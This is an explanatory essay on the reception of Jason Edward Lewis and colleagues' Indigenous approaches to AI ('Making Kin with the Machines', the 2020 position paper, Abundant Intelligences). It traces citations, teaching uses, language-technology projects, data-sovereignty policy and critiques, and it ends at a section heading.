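# Influence and critical reception of Jason Edward Lewis's Indigenous approaches to AI

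## What did Lewis and his co-authors propose?

Jason Edward Lewis is a digital media theorist, poet and software designer, and a professor of computation arts at Concordia University in Montreal. He is Hawaiian and Samoan. He began his career in Silicon Valley. That experience led him to ask how a worldview affects the technologies people discover and develop, according to *Indigenous-Led AI*, a profile by the New Frontiers in Research Fund, one of his Canadian funders.

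Lewis's proposals for artificial intelligence appear in three collective projects. He was lead author of the essay "Making Kin with the Machines" (2018), edited a position paper on Indigenous protocol and AI (2020), and now co-directs a research programme called Abundant Intelligences. Other people contributed large parts of all three, and the ideas in them sometimes differ.

### Making Kin with the Machines

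The essay began as a reply to "Resisting Reduction", a 2017 manifesto by Joi Ito, then director of the MIT Media Lab. In the manifesto, subtitled *Designing our Complex Future with Machines*, Ito criticized the idea of the Singularity, the belief that AI will grow exponentially until it supersedes humans and solves the problems they could not. He considered this belief a religion of people for whom computers had always worked. He instead proposed "extended intelligence", arguing that designers should think about the whole system that joins humans and machines, and should prefer humility to control.

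The Media Lab and MIT Press then invited responses. More than 260 people entered the competition, and after a double-blind review the judges chose ten essays, each of which won $10,000, according to MIT News in *Reveling in a complex, unknowable future*. Making Kin, one of the ten, appeared in the *Journal of Design and Science* in July 2018, and MIT Press reprinted it as the opening chapter of *Against Reduction* (2021), by Arista, Costanza-Chock and colleagues.

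Lewis, Arista and colleagues (2018), in *Making Kin with the Machines*, share Ito's dislike of the Singularity but think he still puts humans at the centre. Their evidence is rather thin. They quote him approving of the engineering association IEEE's design guidelines, which are built around human well-being, and stress the word "human". But Ito's sentence went on to contrast well-being with economic impact, and he measured flourishing by the vigour of whole systems. Their views still differ, because Ito asks how machines can be responsible parts of a larger system, while Lewis and his co-authors also ask what people owe the machines.

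Their reply rests on relationality, the view that beings and knowledge are constituted by their relationships rather than by properties they have alone. On this view, each person has a circle of relationships with human and non-human kin, to whom they owe respect and reciprocity. The four authors propose to bring AI into this circle, from background programs and robot dogs to any future machine with a mind, and to stop treating it as a mere tool or a slave.

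They give two reasons. First, many Indigenous peoples have kept languages and customs for dealing with non-human beings, which gives them a head start on a problem that Western thought has barely defined. Second, people who were themselves once declared non-human know that keeping human-like slaves harms a society by debasing every human relationship it affects, including the master's. The second reason does not depend on the first, and it would have force even if no machine ever had an inner life.

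The authors insist that there is no single Indigenous epistemology (way of gaining, testing and passing on knowledge) and that none of them speaks for a community. They also say they do not know whether such local frameworks can be extended into general guidelines. Three of them then write separately, each from one tradition.

Noelani Arista, a historian at the University of Hawaiʻi, starts from the story of Hāloa, a stillborn child of the sky father. Kalo, or taro, the staple food of the Hawaiian people, grew from his buried body. A second child took his name, so Hawaiians and kalo are siblings, and families still avoid arguing at meals when poi, which is made from taro, is present. Arista draws on stories like this for the standard of *pono*, meaning what is correct, balanced and beneficial. Pono includes the health of both land and people, and it cannot be reduced to one party's gain.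 She thinks present-day AI fails that standard because people imagine it as a tool or slave that adds to the wealth and *mana* (power, life force, prestige) of its developers, an imbalance that also upsets relations among humans. She suggests recasting AI as ʻĀIna, a play on *ʻāina*, the Hawaiian word for land, and treating it as people should treat whatever nourishes them. Arguably, an AI that nourishes nobody would have a weaker claim to such treatment.

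Archer Pechawis, a Plains Cree artist, sets part of his account in a science-fiction future with conscious machines. His key term is *wahkohtawin*, the state of being related to others. The Cree language sorts things into animate and inanimate, but the line moves: some toys are inanimate until a child plays with them, and a record player is animate where a radio is not. Everything on either side has a place in the circle of kinship. When Pechawis asked the language keeper Keith Goulet whether Cree people would accept AIs as kin, Goulet went straight to the forms of address, such as *nisîmis* for an AI that is a younger sibling. Goulet's personal answer was yes, with a proviso: he would not treat a baby giraffe as he treats his baby grandchild. (Pechawis also reports that most of the guests at a dinner party he gave, nearly all of them Native, were against the idea.)

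His practical suggestions follow from the worry that an AI takes on the values of whoever builds it. Indigenous developers could create programming languages grounded in Cree understanding. But Indigenous people make up only about 5% of Canada's population and 2% of the United States', so at best they would build a small share of the world's AI. He therefore also suggests teaching self-aware AIs Indigenous languages and welcoming them into cultural life, perhaps even into ceremonies.

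Suzanne Kite, an Oglala Lakota artist who was then a doctoral student at Concordia, starts with protocol, a community's established rules for how to act towards others, including non-human beings. Her example is the *huŋká*, a Lakota ceremony for making relatives. Anyone who wants to enter into it should first consider whether they can provide the feasts, then give away their possessions. The ceremony joins humans to other humans, but Kite draws from it the rule that all relationships are based on reciprocity.

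Kite then turns to what machines are made of. In Lakota cosmology, humans can see spirits and draw them out but cannot create them, so any spirit an AI has must come from somewhere other than its engineers. Stones, in this cosmology, are ancestors who see, know and speak. Because computers are made from materials taken out of the ground, Kite holds that a relationship with AI is also a relationship with "the mines and the stones", and with everything that mining has exploited. She explicitly declines to argue about which entities are intelligent enough to deserve relations. A year later, in a conversation that Garcia recorded in *There Is No "Artificial" Intelligence*, she remarked drily that the only thing that interested her about Western machine learning was that its makers had needed a new language to communicate with rocks.

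The three reach the same conclusion from different premises, so an objection to one account may not apply to the others. Showing that today's systems have no minds would be relevant to Pechawis's welcome for self-aware machines, though he already treats such machines as speculation. It would have little bearing on the views of Kite, who traces relations through minerals, or Arista, whose test is whether the exchange is balanced.

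### The position paper

The next step was to put the question to more people. The Indigenous Protocol and Artificial Intelligence Working Group's *Indigenous Protocol and Artificial Intelligence Position Paper* (2020) gives more than one origin for the group's work. One is Making Kin, which grew from conversations between Arista and Lewis. Arista spotted the competition and forwarded the call. Another is a 2017 paper that Angie Abdilla, who runs an Indigenous consultancy in Australia, co-wrote on what Aboriginal ways of remembering knowledge could offer to pattern recognition in robots.

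The group held two workshops on Oʻahu, Hawaiʻi, in 2019. Thirty-five people accepted invitations to the first, on 1 and 2 March. Most were Indigenous people from North America, the Pacific, Australia and Aotearoa (New Zealand), and they included engineers, artists, language keepers and policy specialists. In one exercise, they imagined their own community gathering 50 to 100 years in the future, and the object or being through which the community would deal with AI. Many feared that outsiders would misuse traditional knowledge, so the participants agreed to review the paper together before publication. The second workshop, from 26 May to 2 June, was a residency in two private houses, where a smaller group wrote drafts and built software.

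The result is a deliberately uneven collection of fourteen contributions. The group explains that a unified statement would flatten differences between peoples. The linguist Hēmi Whaanga asks in an essay whether AI will be a new coloniser. Ashley Cordes, a Coquille media scholar, argues for Indigenous communities using blockchain and AI to run their business. Kite uses the steps for building a sweat lodge to work out how to build a computer, and Lewis contributes a poem sequence in which young Hawaiians grow up alongside three AIs of different design. Five participants also built Hua Kiʻi, a prototype app that recognises objects and supplies the Hawaiian words for them. Michael Running Wolf, one of the app's engineers, offers a harsher vision in a short story where a sovereign Hawaiʻi requires visitors to use an AI guide and steers their behaviour with social credit scores.

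The nearest thing to a common position is a set of seven guidelines, which the group labels version 1 and leaves unranked:

- Locality: design AI systems in partnership with specific Indigenous communities, so that the systems help care for those communities and still connect to the wider world.
- Relationality and reciprocity: build systems to understand how humans and non-humans depend on one another, and let each community decide what place AI has among them.
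- Responsibility, relevance and accountability: a system developed by, with or for Indigenous communities answers to those communities first.
- Governance from protocol: use Indigenous protocols as the foundation for rules on the use, role and rights of AI.
- The cultural nature of computing: designers should know their own cultural assumptions, be wary of the biases these bring, and make room for other frameworks.
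- The extended stack: judge the ethics of the whole system, from the extraction of its materials and energy to their return to the earth, by a standard of doing no harm.
- Data sovereignty: Indigenous communities control how others solicit, collect, analyse and use their data.

The last guideline applies Indigenous data sovereignty, an idea used well beyond AI, which is the right of Indigenous peoples to control data about them and from them. A government or company could adopt it, along with the guidelines on locality and accountability, without believing anything about kinship. The second guideline does involve a belief about kinship, but the group are not consistent about it. Their introduction treats it as an open question whether AI belongs in the circle of relationships at all, while the guideline states that AI systems are part of it and leaves only their status to each community.

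Accounts of who set the group up differ slightly. The position paper names CIFAR, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, as the main funder, through its AI & Society programme, with supplementary money from Canada's Social Sciences and Humanities Research Council, Lewis's Initiative for Indigenous Futures and Abdilla's firm, Old Ways, New. Davidson (2020), writing for CIFAR, lists the leaders as Lewis, Abdilla, the Oxford researcher ʻŌiwi Parker Jones and Fox Harrell of MIT. Old Ways, New says it "co-founded and funded" the group in 2018 and that the Hawaiʻi meeting brought together forty Indigenous technologists. The position paper gives the number as thirty-five, several of them non-Indigenous. The co-founding claim is well supported, since Abdilla was a co-investigator on the CIFAR grant and helped to organise the first workshop. The firm also paid for part of the work, though CIFAR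 paid for most of it.

### Abundant Intelligences

The workshops led to Abundant Intelligences, a far larger Indigenous-led research programme that tries to design AI from Indigenous knowledge systems. Lewis co-directs it with Whaanga, who is now at Massey University in New Zealand. Its central claim, a slogan of Lewis's, is that the AI industry and its academic partners have an epistemology problem, not an ethics problem (Lewis, Whaanga and Yolgörmez, 2024, *Abundant intelligences*).

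This is a claim about causes, not a denial of ethical problems, and the same paper repeatedly criticises bias, surveillance and racial injustice. Lewis and his co-authors argue that engineers build on assumptions they seldom examine: that the user is an individual, that individuals put their own well-being first, that culture is a side effect, that text can do without context, and that only instrumental knowledge is useful. In their view, systems built this way fail to account for trust, care and community, which leads to the harms, and ethical rules added afterwards do not change the underlying assumptions. They also criticise standard definitions of intelligence for treating it as something a single agent has. They say that these ways of knowing explain the failings only "in part", a qualification the slogan omits.

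This starting point differs from that of most technical work on AI safety. None of the three works is organised around AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems reliably pursue what people intend or value, or around frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Pechawis does, however, write that he fears hyper-intelligent machines in the service of governments and corporations.

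Most of the money comes from Canada's New Frontiers in Research Fund, which puts its grant at more than 22 million Canadian dollars. The University of Hawaiʻi (2023) puts it at 23 million, or about 17 million US dollars. The Social Sciences and Humanities Research Council also gave a partnership grant, and the MacArthur Foundation awarded a further $500,000 in 2023, according to its *Concordia University* grant page. Funding runs from 1 March 2023 to 28 February 2029. The team started with 37 co-investigators and collaborators, and the programme's site, Abundant Intelligences, later listed 48.

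The researchers work in local groups called Pods, each linking a research laboratory with nearby Indigenous communities. Lewis and colleagues described four in 2024 and hoped for at least six. One, at two universities in Alberta and Ontario, is looking for ways to build Blackfoot and Haudenosaunee stories into how AI systems understand the world. The Hawaiian Pod is designing decision tools for soil health that draw on ancestral farming practice and soil science. In New Zealand, researchers hold discussions on *marae*, the communal grounds of Māori tribes, about how AI should handle Māori data. Kite's Pod, at Bard College in New York State, combines Lakota art-making with dream science and wearable devices. All the Pods work under Indigenous data sovereignty, starting from the principles of ownership, control, access and possession that First Nations in Canada have set out.

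The working method has six overlapping phases, from understanding a community's knowledge and imagining uses for it to building a system and making it part of community life. The third phase, which the team calls "formalize", looks like the hardest. The team must turn stories, songs and practices into something a machine can read, but they say Indigenous knowledge preserves the complexity of lived experience and is hard to abstract. They list as the programme's most significant risk that combining Indigenous knowledge with AI may prove too difficult, or may not change AI research in the way they hope.

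It is early to say whether they were right to worry, because the programme is scheduled to focus mainly on technical problems in AI research only in its last two years, which begin in March 2027. The first two years are mainly for bringing knowledge frameworks together, and the next two are for imagining and designing future systems.

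## Who has taken up the work, and what have they used it for?

Research on AI and Indigenous peoples is a small field. A systematic review cited in Sapignoli and Hudson's *Indigenous-led futures in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found 53 peer-reviewed publications between 2013 and 2023, six of them Indigenous-led. That review, *Indigenous peoples and artificial intelligence* (Perera, Vidanaarachchi and colleagues, 2025), sorts the literature into four categories. Two concern what AI can do for Indigenous knowledge, and one covers the pitfalls of AI for Indigenous peoples. The fourth, where Making Kin mostly belongs, covers what Indigenous knowledge could do for AI.

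The New Real's *Beyond Human-Centered AI*, written by a self-described outsider, describes the field as a closely knit community with "a small number of prominent voices". The Indigenous Protocol and Artificial Intelligence Working Group's position paper credits more than twenty authors, several of whom work on related projects. One of these projects may therefore resemble the paper simply because someone who co-wrote it is on the team.

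### Citations in passing

Paul (2025), in *Principles for Environmental Justice in Technology*, offers twelve questions for people who design, govern or study technology. The questions extend the principles that the American environmental justice movement adopted in 1991. Paul cites Making Kin three times, always alongside other works. Two of the citations support strong claims: that humans, other beings and technologies belong to networks of kinship and mutual responsibility, and that kinship and reciprocity are "operational imperatives" as well as ethical aspirations.

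Even so, kinship does not appear among the twelve questions. Paul asks whether a technology is anti-racist, who holds power over it, whether its relationship with nature is regenerative, and whether it is accountable for cleaning up past damage. In these questions, reciprocity is something people owe each other and the land. Paul does not ask what people might owe the technology, which was the question the essay had added to the debate.

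Two 2025 papers about public participation in AI, *Co-Producing AI* and *The Right to AI*, list the position paper in their references. This shows that the work has reached people outside Indigenous studies, but it is weak evidence that the work changed either paper's proposals.

### Summaries and teaching

In May 2021 Muriam Fancy, then network engagement manager at the non-profit Montreal AI Ethics Institute, summarised the essay by Lewis and colleagues for a general audience. Unlike Paul, Fancy explains the circle of relationships, goes through the Hawaiian, Cree and Lakota accounts, and warns that the relationships they describe do not generalise, because they belong to particular territories, protocols and genealogies.

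Fancy leaves out the essay's awkward parts, though. Fancy doesn't mention the opposition of Pechawis's dinner guests, and says only that people's acceptance of AI as kin depended on how human or natural it was and in what capacity they would include it. Fancy also omits Kite's argument about mines and stones, which is the essay's clearest link between kinship and the physical making of computers. Fancy praises the essay, raises no objections and apologises in advance for any mistakes.

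The Montreal AI Ethics Institute (2021) also included Making Kin among the research summaries in its report on the state of AI ethics. The report had chapters on creativity, the environment and geopolitics, and Making Kin appeared in "Outside the boxes", the chapter for everything else, between an item on Google Maps and one on trust in AI. This suggests that the editors liked it but weren't sure where it fitted.

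University teachers have used the work as well. Kormandy's *Making Kin With Machines*, a student summary written for a course on Indigenous new media at the University of British Columbia, opens with one of the essay's questions, which is how Indigenous people can reconcile the bodily experience of being on the land with the disembodied experience of virtual spaces. Fancy quotes the same question. It applies to the internet as much as to AI, and a reader can take it seriously without deciding whether a machine could be a relative. The University of Waikato's *Indigenous AI* reading list includes the position paper alongside statements on data sovereignty, and the University of São Paulo's course platform has a copy of the paper.

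Two school districts in British Columbia have been more cautious. Abby Schools (2025), in Abbotsford, recommends Lewis's video "Indigenous AI 101" to teachers and suggests they read about the working group. But it also asks them not to use AI with Indigenous knowledge without specific permission from the Nation that knowledge comes from, and it calls using AI to create Indigenous lessons cultural appropriation. West Vancouver Schools' *AI and Indigenous Learning* (2025) points to the same projects and gives teachers questions to ask themselves, including "What is AI learning from me?"

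In these guides, protocol mainly means getting permission. That is a fair reading of the position paper, whose guidelines put communities in control of their data, but it is very different from Pechawis's hope of welcoming self-aware AIs into cultural life. The two positions are compatible, since Pechawis was writing about what Indigenous people might choose to do and the schools are limiting what everyone else does. But a teacher who read only the school guidance would have little idea that the people it recommends want to build AI.

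Outside education, The Eastern Door, a newspaper in the Mohawk community of Kahnawake, covered the 2024 paper on Abundant Intelligences. Its article quoted Lewis as saying that AI systems amplify existing prejudices against women, minorities and Indigenous people, a criticism many people in AI ethics already share.

### Language technology and human-computer interaction

The most detailed outside example comes from Brazil, where about 200 languages survive and most could disappear by the end of the century. Since 2022, IBM Research and the University of São Paulo have worked together to build software for some of these languages. *Harnessing the Power of Artificial Intelligence to Vitalize Endangered Indigenous Languages* (Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues, 2024) describes weekly two-hour workshops at a school in a Guarani Mbya community on the edge of São Paulo, where students tried prototypes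 and discussed how to improve them.

One result was a writing assistant with simple dictionaries, word prediction and basic translation. Guarani Mbya has about 6,000 speakers in Brazil and little digitised text, so the team could not train a translator from scratch. Instead, they fine-tuned a good German–English translator by training it further on a small amount of data, mostly from dictionaries, schoolbooks and folk tales.

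Pinhanez and colleagues call the position paper "a more specific guide for AI-related work" than general research ethics provides, and they note that it includes methods for designing tools. Then they turn to rules from a paper of their own, published in 2023, which they call damage containment:

- Everyone who handles the language data must understand the ethical issues and the danger of releasing it without authorisation.
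- The team does not release the data or the models publicly, or even share them with other AI researchers.
- They test and deploy prototypes only with the community's express authorisation, because the software may produce offensive language.
- They tell the community what data and models exist and what is wrong with them, and set up protocols for controlling their use.

These four rules fit the position paper's guidelines on accountability and data sovereignty quite well. The team cites the paper respectfully, but does not derive the rules from it or build the software on its guidelines. None of the rules depends on kinship with machines.

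The project adopts "relational accountability", the principle that researchers and communities share responsibility for maintaining their relationship, and credits it to Linda Tuhiwai Smith and Shawn Wilson's work on Indigenous research methods. Indigenous scholars had been writing about relationships in research long before Making Kin, so a technical paper that mentions relationality may have taken the idea from them rather than from Making Kin.

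The Brazilian rules also show a practical problem with Paul's framework. Paul's tenth question asks whether all the information about a technology's creation is openly accessible. For a repair manual that is a reasonable demand. A language model, however, carries traces of the text it learned from, and the Brazilian team withholds its models for the community's protection. (Paul does say elsewhere that openness should be "careful" and used where appropriate.)

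Other recent work derives similar rules from data sovereignty. *IKTRACE* (2026) describes software that finds and classifies Indigenous knowledge in academic papers. Inuit partners told the developers that data sovereignty covers knowledge and language and includes a right to control how researchers position communities in their writing. The developers drew on experts with close ties to community members, and they intend for those members to check the results directly.

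In human-computer interaction, Gupta, Stephenson and colleagues (2026), in *Lighting The Way For Those Not Here*, studied how technology helps and hinders the search for missing and murdered Indigenous people in North America. They collected 123,029 web pages, analysed 140 of them, and recommend that researchers recognise Indigenous sovereignty over data. They prefer the word "relatives" to "people" or "women" because many advocates use it to stress kinship. These relatives are all human, so a search for the word "kinship" in this literature would overstate the influence of Making Kin.

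### Anthropology and the Māori projects

Sapignoli and Hudson discuss the work more fully than anyone else outside the working group. They present the position paper as a founding statement of Indigenous AI and take up the 2019 workshops' question of what AI might have become if Indigenous epistemologies had shaped it from the start. They explain Arista's, Pechawis's and Kite's accounts separately and, unlike Fancy, keep the material on minerals and supply chains. They read the three accounts together as a call to reimagine AI as non-human kin and to develop languages, protocols and technical systems for living with it.

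That is firmer than the originals, because Sapignoli and Hudson leave out both Pechawis's reluctant guests and the doubts about kinship in the position paper's introduction. Their article is only partly an outside view. Sapignoli is a non-Indigenous anthropologist at the University of Milan, but Hudson, at the University of Waikato in New Zealand, has worked in the same networks as the working group's members for more than a decade.

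They contribute a distinction between four ways in which Indigenous people engage with AI. A community may use existing systems as they are or refuse them, adapt them with its own data and rules, try to decolonise AI by challenging who owns and governs it, or try to indigenise AI by redesigning it around the community's own view of the world. A single project can combine several of these approaches, though Making Kin and Abundant Intelligences mainly take the last.

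The project they studied most closely began with such ambitions but had to scale them back. Tikanga in Technology, which Hudson led at Waikato from 2020 to 2025, set out to build Māori cultural protocols (*tikanga*) into digital infrastructure and AI. Te Taka Keegan, who had earlier led the development of Google's Māori-language interface, headed its team for indigenising AI, which included Whaanga. Keegan tested how well existing AI models handled questions in Māori and looked into creating a Māori generative model.

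He concluded that an entirely Māori model would cost too much, but that existing models could be adapted by giving them controlled access to Māori knowledge held in repositories under Māori authority. For the project as a whole, too, indigenising technology came to mean asserting authority over as many parts of the AI chain as possible. Cost forced the change, so we can learn little from it about whether AI can be kin. It does suggest that even a sympathetic team that includes a contributor to the position paper will find it easier to gain control over data than to build a new kind of machine.

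The project produced guidance as well as experiments. About 80 people attended a two-day gathering at Waikato in August 2022. Paul Brown, from the project's decolonising team, presented a framework there for judging whether an algorithm is culturally appropriate. The discussion contributed to a set of principles for Māori algorithmic sovereignty and ten rules for developers. Participants wanted to keep control of the process, protect Māori knowledge and see tangible benefits for their communities.

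Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, has gone further in building working systems. In ten days it gathered more than 200,000 recorded phrases from 2,500 contributors, which gave it 300 hours of labelled speech. It used its speech data to develop speech recognition and an online transcription service, and its licence requires that any use of the data benefit Māori. Te Hiku may well have influenced the position paper rather than followed it. Keoni Mahelona of Te Hiku co-wrote the paper, and Sapignoli and Hudson credit the broadcaster's success to decades of community relationships.

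Angie Abdilla's firm, Old Ways, New, has a more direct connection. Its design method turns Aboriginal cultural protocols into standards and rules that software can follow. None of the other projects comes closer to the guideline on basing governance on protocol, but Abdilla was a member of the working group and is developing her own ideas.

A project can also resemble the position paper's proposals without having drawn on them. The geneticist Keolu Fox and his collaborators want to put small data centres, powered by renewable energy, on the lands of Native nations in the United States. Their model is the *ahupuaʻa*, the Hawaiian system for managing land and water from the mountains to the sea. The plan would fit the paper's guideline on extraction and energy, but Sapignoli and Hudson trace it to Hawaiian land management and Fox's concern with Indigenous genomic data, and do not say that it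 came from Lewis's group.

### Policy and data sovereignty

Indigenous data sovereignty is the idea that has spread furthest in policy, but it has a separate history. In cloud computing, "data sovereignty" means that data falls under the law of the country where it is stored. Indigenous scholars reinterpreted the term so that data would follow the laws and protocols of the nation it comes from. Sapignoli and Hudson date the movement's first foundational workshop to 2015 and the resulting book to 2016, both before Making Kin.

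Two sets of principles, neither created by Lewis's working group, put the idea into usable form. The Pods of Abundant Intelligences start from the First Nations principles of ownership, control, access and possession, known as OCAP. The CARE principles (collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics) came from a 2018 workshop in Botswana that included delegates from Africa and Latin America.

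According to Sapignoli and Hudson, CARE has since entered national and international policy frameworks. Hudson is not a neutral source, having co-written CARE and co-founded the alliance that promotes it. Some outside support comes from a 2023 UNESCO publication by Llanes-Ortiz, quoted by Pinhanez and colleagues, which argues that people developing AI for Indigenous languages must respect Indigenous rights and the principles of data sovereignty.

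The United Nations devoted its 2025 International Day of the World's Indigenous Peoples to AI. Participants objected to companies taking Indigenous data for training, to generative systems misrepresenting cultures, and to decisions made without Indigenous governing bodies. In a 2026 report, the secretariat of the UN's Permanent Forum on Indigenous Issues saw benefits for language revival and environmental monitoring, but warned of biased algorithms and weak protection for collective rights. Sapignoli and Hudson describe both the event and the report in terms of rights and control, and do not connect either to Making Kin or the position paper, so their account is no basis for crediting Lewis with influencing UN policy.

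Universities have taken a similar approach. UBC CTLT Indigenous Initiatives' *AI Reflections* (2025) discusses AI in terms of data sovereignty. It counts data about or from Indigenous people as Indigenous data, along with anything collected from their territories.

This preference must be partly practical. A ministry can require in a contract that a community approve any use of its recordings, and a court can decide whether the supplier complied. It is hard to think of an equivalent clause for treating an AI system as a younger sibling.

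The setting of a discussion may also affect which questions people raise about AI, and people mostly write policy in meeting rooms. In 2020, researchers in New Zealand held three gatherings about AI with Māori and Pacific communities. Sapignoli and Hudson report that the discussion at a university was about risks and benefits. When people talked while restoring a carved post or during a kava ceremony, they went on to deeper questions, such as where AI came from and whether any gods were associated with it.

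Policy retains some relationality. Sapignoli and Hudson describe CARE as centred on relational accountability, a phrase the Brazilian team also uses. But this accountability is between those who hold data and the people the data concerns, and a government can accept it while still regarding AI as a tool.

Canadian public funders have paid for much of Lewis's work, but funding research does not make its findings government policy. Abdilla has come closer to policy by co-writing a 2025 communiqué on Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander AI futures, which grew out of a community workshop. It proposes to governments a ten-year vision based on Indigenous knowledge, care for Country (the land and everything connected with it) and participation in national and international governance. Sapignoli and Hudson see a risk that powerful institutions will recognise Indigenous AI but leave their own systems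 largely unchanged. They add that funding programmes often require Indigenous communities to reshape their plans to fit someone else's framework.

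## Do the ideas hold for Indigenous communities in general, and for everyone else?

Lewis, Arista, Pechawis and Kite believe that knowledge comes from particular territories, and that people share it through the language, stories and ceremonies of those territories. They write that Indigenous epistemologies do not treat abstraction or generalisation as a higher kind of thinking. Yet in the same essay they hope to change how humans "as a species" treat AI, which a few companies build and people use almost everywhere.

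### Local knowledge and a global technology

A sceptic could object that *pono*, the Hawaiian standard of balance, may get its authority from the relations between Hawaiians, their land and their ancestors. A programmer in Warsaw has none of those relations. Pono would then give the programmer either no guidance or only a more general principle, perhaps "consider everyone your product affects", which the programmer could have learned from a textbook on engineering ethics.

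Arista herself gives an example of such thinning. She complains that the American tourist industry has exoticised the Hawaiian concept of *aloha* as "love, hello and goodbye". In 2015 she began a two-year project to restore some of its meaning, sharing a word a day in a Facebook group called "365 Days of Aloha". She had planned to explain the concept's deeper meanings one at a time, but decided readers needed far more context. So she added recordings of songs, chants and hula to the definitions, and asked people to correct her mistakes. If one concept takes that much teaching, a page of design guidelines is unlikely to convey several.

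The authors do not claim to speak for any community, and they leave open whether their frameworks can scale. "But we must try," they add, because the assumptions designers make now will become part of the machines and shape them for decades. They also borrow the anthropologist Genevieve Bell's question of where AI's country would be if it had one. They answer that AI belongs to a country that excludes most of the world's ways of knowing.

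Engineers in California also work from local assumptions, and they apply them elsewhere without worrying much about whether they fit. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that today's AI rests on neutral standards, but it doesn't resolve the dilemma, because Cree or Lakota ideas may fit other places no better than Californian ones do.

A more promising reply is that the approach generalizes as a practice. Developers would begin from the protocol of whichever community they are building for, and the rules could differ every time. This fits the position paper's guideline, quoted in *AI and relationships*, a University of British Columbia blog post, that AI's place in the circle of relationships depends on specific communities and their protocols for "incorporating new entities". The Warsaw programmer would not have to adopt pono, but would have to find out who will live with the system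 and what rules those people already have for dealing with newcomers, and then let them decide.

This works well for software that serves a single community. The Guarani Mbya writing assistant and Te Hiku's speech recognition come from very different places, but in both cases the developers accepted limits that suited the people whose language it was, without needing a theory that covered both projects.

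The practice works less well without a community that shares a protocol and has people entitled to interpret it. The users of a general-purpose chatbot are mostly strangers and have neither. The practice also becomes somewhat less distinctive as it spreads, since much of it consists of asking people first and accepting their answer, which is sound advice but hardly requires a new epistemology.

The guideline also presupposes that AI belongs in the circle, but a community might consult its own protocol and decide that it doesn't. The community would then be contradicting the guideline by following the practice. If the practice is what matters, the working group should treat AI's membership as one possible outcome.

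Making Kin argues that keeping human-like slaves debases the master's other relationships. This argument doesn't depend on territory, so anyone could accept it. However, it draws on the history of people enslaving people, and Making Kin offers no evidence that giving orders to software has a similar effect. Psychologists could test whether it does, and the answer might differ between a spreadsheet and a talking robot.

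### Differences between Indigenous peoples

A reader might also suspect the essay of romanticism or of merging many peoples into one, and its opening gives some grounds for this. The authors write that Indigenous communities "worldwide" have kept the languages and protocols for talking with non-human kin. On the next page they limit themselves to nations in North America and the Pacific. The worldwide claim goes well beyond the evidence in the three accounts that follow, which cover only three peoples.

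They also believe that Indigenous epistemologies are "much better at respectfully accommodating the non-human". To support that comparison, they would need to show how communities treat non-humans as well as what those communities believe about them. Kite's sources are similarly mixed. Her definition of interiority, roughly a mind or soul, comes from Philippe Descola, an anthropologist of South American peoples, and part of her account of Lakota thought comes from a study of nineteenth-century belief. She balances these with the words of her grandfather, Standing Cloud, on stones as ancestors.

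The charge is only partly fair, however. The authors warn that Indigenous thought varies within nations as well as between them, and Pechawis reports an argument that went against him, which a romantic would probably have left out.

### The dinner party and the phone call

At a dinner in early 2018, friends of Pechawis from several different nations rejected his idea of AI as kin. He was surprised by their opposition, and especially by how vehement some of them were. One guest later wrote in an email that AI "has been advanced already as exploitative, capitalist technology", and that this did not bode well for making it kin.

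The guest's objection is about who makes AI and for what purpose, and it doesn't depend on whether the AI is conscious. It would still apply to a future machine with a rich inner life if a company had built it to exploit people.

Pechawis asked Keith Goulet the question by telephone that May. Goulet gave a conditional yes but predicted that many Cree people would flatly refuse. Pechawis thought he was probably right, and concluded that acceptance depends on several things, especially how human or natural an AI seems. That conclusion fits Goulet's condition about the baby giraffe but not the email, whose writer mentioned neither quality.

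He called his guests' fears valid and then wrote that Cree understanding "tells us these machines are our kin". That claim went further than his evidence allowed. One respected language keeper had agreed conditionally, and most of the guests had disagreed. He had also said earlier that he spoke only for himself and that his grasp of Cree understanding was imperfect. The guests came from different nations, so their opposition doesn't settle what Cree thought implies, but his sentence is best read as a personal conviction.

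### The Macquarie study

A dinner party is a poor sample, but Bronwyn Carlson and Tamika Worrell of Macquarie University in Australia have since asked Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people about AI more systematically. Their *Relational Futures* reports initial findings from a continuing project. It draws on an online survey of 36 people and on yarning circles, a form of group conversation, in which 22 people took part.

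In *'No accountability, no checks and balances, no responsibility'*, Carlson and Worrell (2026) showed participants a picture of an "AI Elder", an older Indigenous man in high-tech gear, and asked whether such a thing could be useful, for example for reconnecting to culture. Participants bluntly asked whom the Elder would speak for and answer to, and how it could have any real relationship to a community. The researchers concluded that AI "can't be in relationship in that way", because it cannot carry obligations or be accountable over time as Elders are.

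In *Been briefed*, a commentary on the report, Elliott Bledsoe (2026) uses the phrase "false relationality" to sum up this concern that AI will bypass reciprocal relationships, in conflict with Indigenous values grounded in "kinship, responsibility, and accountability". Participants often used AI but tended not to feel confident about it. They worried about bias in health, policing and child protection, and about companies extracting cultural knowledge.

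This challenges Making Kin more than an objection from someone who thinks kinship is only for humans would. The participants care about relationships and obligations, as Lewis and his co-authors do, and for that reason they would not give a machine an Elder's place. However, Carlson and Worrell were not responding to the essay, and their sample is far too small to show what Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people in general think. Their study also doesn't cover Hawaiian, Cree or Lakota views.

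The question they asked was also demanding, because an Elder has authority over culture that a younger sibling does not. Someone could refuse an AI Elder but accept an AI that people look after and teach. But if AI cannot carry obligations, that counts against treating it as any relative from whom people expect something in return. Lewis and his co-authors quote the Dakota philosopher Vine Deloria Jr., who held that respect includes seeking covenants with other forms of life "on a mutually agreeable basis", but they do not explain how an AI would agree to a covenant.

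Arista's account offers a partial answer. Hawaiians count taro as family even though it, too, cannot make promises. On that model, AI would need to nourish people, and whether it understood any duty to do so would matter less. The participants in Australia might still object that people ask AI for advice on culture, which they don't do with taro.

They still saw a use for AI in reviving languages and making services easier to reach, and one feared above all that Indigenous people would "get left behind". *Relational Futures* recommends, among other things, Indigenous leadership in AI governance and clear limits on AI in care and other relational settings, with humans remaining accountable.

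Others treat AI as a means to an end. The Canadian Press' *Create change why these Indigenous entrepreneurs are leaning into AI* (2026) quotes the founder of a startup, Gwin, who sees a chance to make changes "at a scale that we couldn't do at a human pace". The telecommunications company Telus has agreed to be the first to test her firm's tool. She respects what Indigenous communities want, and says she would happily walk away if they did not like the tool, but she does not suggest that it is a relative.

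### Taking without consent

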